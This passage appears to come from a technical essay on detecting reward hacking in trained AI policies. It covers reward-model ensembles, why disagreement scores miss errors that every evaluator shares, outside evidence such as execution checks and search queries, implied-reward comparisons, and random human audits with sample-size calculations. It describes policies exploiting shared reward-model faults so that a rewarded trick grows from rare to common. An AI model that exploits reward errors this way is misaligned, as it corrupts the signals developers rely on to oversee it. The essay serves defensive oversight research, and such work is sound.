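Averaging keeps the first trick rare, and the variance in the models' scores might also flag it. The second trick spreads to most of the policy's answers without raising the disagreement score at all, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect on it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction between errors that models make separately, which averaging can suppress, and errors that they all reward, which disagreement alone can't rank.

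Disagreement is more useful when the policy trains on only one of the models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. The policy was exploiting faults that the other models didn't share. When a policy trains on all the models together, it gains much less from such faults and benefits most from exploiting the ones that all the models share.

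A search for high predicted reward can find the second trick, which a search for disagreement will miss. ReQueST constructs queries with high predicted reward in every round. Developers working with language models can do something similar by training a policy hard on the average score and showing people what it writes.

### Adding models and outside evidence

To reduce shared errors, developers can start by using reward models built on different base models rather than copies of one base model with different random seeds. But this can't fix a bias in labels that all the models learn from, or recover information that the judges never had. Disagreement exposes an error only if at least one model gets the case right.

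Evidence from outside the ensemble can correct factual mistakes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines preference scores with checks of correctness. For factual claims, a language model compares two answers, identifies a key contradiction between them and writes search-engine queries to resolve it. If the answers don't contradict each other, it writes no queries. A false claim that appears in both answers therefore goes unchecked, much as an error shared by every model in an ensemble produces no disagreement. Checking each answer's main claims separately would avoid this but require more searches.

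In the software example, the best outside evidence is whether the program runs, which a developer can check and record after each installation, whatever the log contains. No such test exists for a question like whether to divert the trolley, where the only relevant evidence is what people think after they have the facts.

### Comparing the policy with the reward model

A policy's own behaviour offers another source of dissent. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the score that a change in behaviour implies:

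implied score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

Christian and colleagues used a version of this formula to compare two language models, as if Llama were a further-trained version of Gemma. They gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use, because very rare words would have distorted the result. "Freedom" had the highest implied score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

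Developers could apply the formula to a policy and the reward models that trained it. Suppose the policy was equally likely to answer "stay" or "divert" before training, and answers "divert" 80% of the time after training with β at 0.1. The odds of "divert" have gone from 1 to 4, so its implied lead in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. If every reward model scores "divert" 0.4 higher than "stay", the formula predicts that a fully trained policy would choose it 98% of the time. The policy does not match the reward models on this question, which would be a reason to ask a person even though the disagreement score is zero.

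The gap between the policy and the reward models could also mean only that training stopped early. A policy that has fully optimised the reward reproduces the reward models' scores, including their errors, so comparing the two reveals nothing. Comparing the reward models with a policy that learned from something else, such as expert-written examples, is more informative.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method relies on a similar contrast. They look for good answers that a reward model underrates, and they also take a policy that writes the kind of answers people reject and steer it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Developers could search directly for shared errors by steering the same policy towards answers that every member of an ensemble scores highly. They would need a policy whose answers are actually bad. One way that Pathmanathan and Huang obtain their policies is with the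 reward model itself, and a policy made that way could inherit the errors that the search is meant to find.

### Random checks of unflagged cases

Random checks don't depend on the models at all. If a share p of unflagged cases are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks is about 4.9%, so 300 checks without an error give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Finding a more common shared error takes far fewer checks. At the 8% error rate in Formenti and colleagues' least contested tenth, 36 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

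Developers need to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering a rare error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. At five minutes per check, this would take 2,500 hours. The first 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including such an error.

Whether a sample reveals a shared error depends heavily on which policy produced it. In the earlier example, the trick that all five models overrate appeared in 0.01% of answers before training and 69% afterwards. Three random answers from the trained policy would include at least one case of it about 97% of the time. People should therefore check a fresh sample after every round of policy training, preferably before the policy goes into use, because training may have made a rare error common.

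This doesn't help with rare situations, such as the five-against-one dilemma, because training the policy doesn't change how often they arise. Developers can instead concentrate the checks on cases where a mistake would be serious. Suppose a type of error occurs in one of every 10,000 cases, and a filter selects the 1% of cases in which someone might die, including all those with the error. The error rate among the selected cases is then one in 100, so 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Drexler's proposed model of what people care about could serve as the filter, even if it couldn't predict what they would approve of. The checks would still be unlikely to include any serious case that the filter misses.

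The people who do the checks also need more time or information than the original annotators had. If they read the same censored log, they will approve the same hidden failure, and 300 checks without an error would be false reassurance. Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgments based on partial information with a few laborious ones based on everything that happened. Random checks are a sensible place for the laborious ones, since reading the full record and testing the result for 300 cases takes 300 hours at an hour each.
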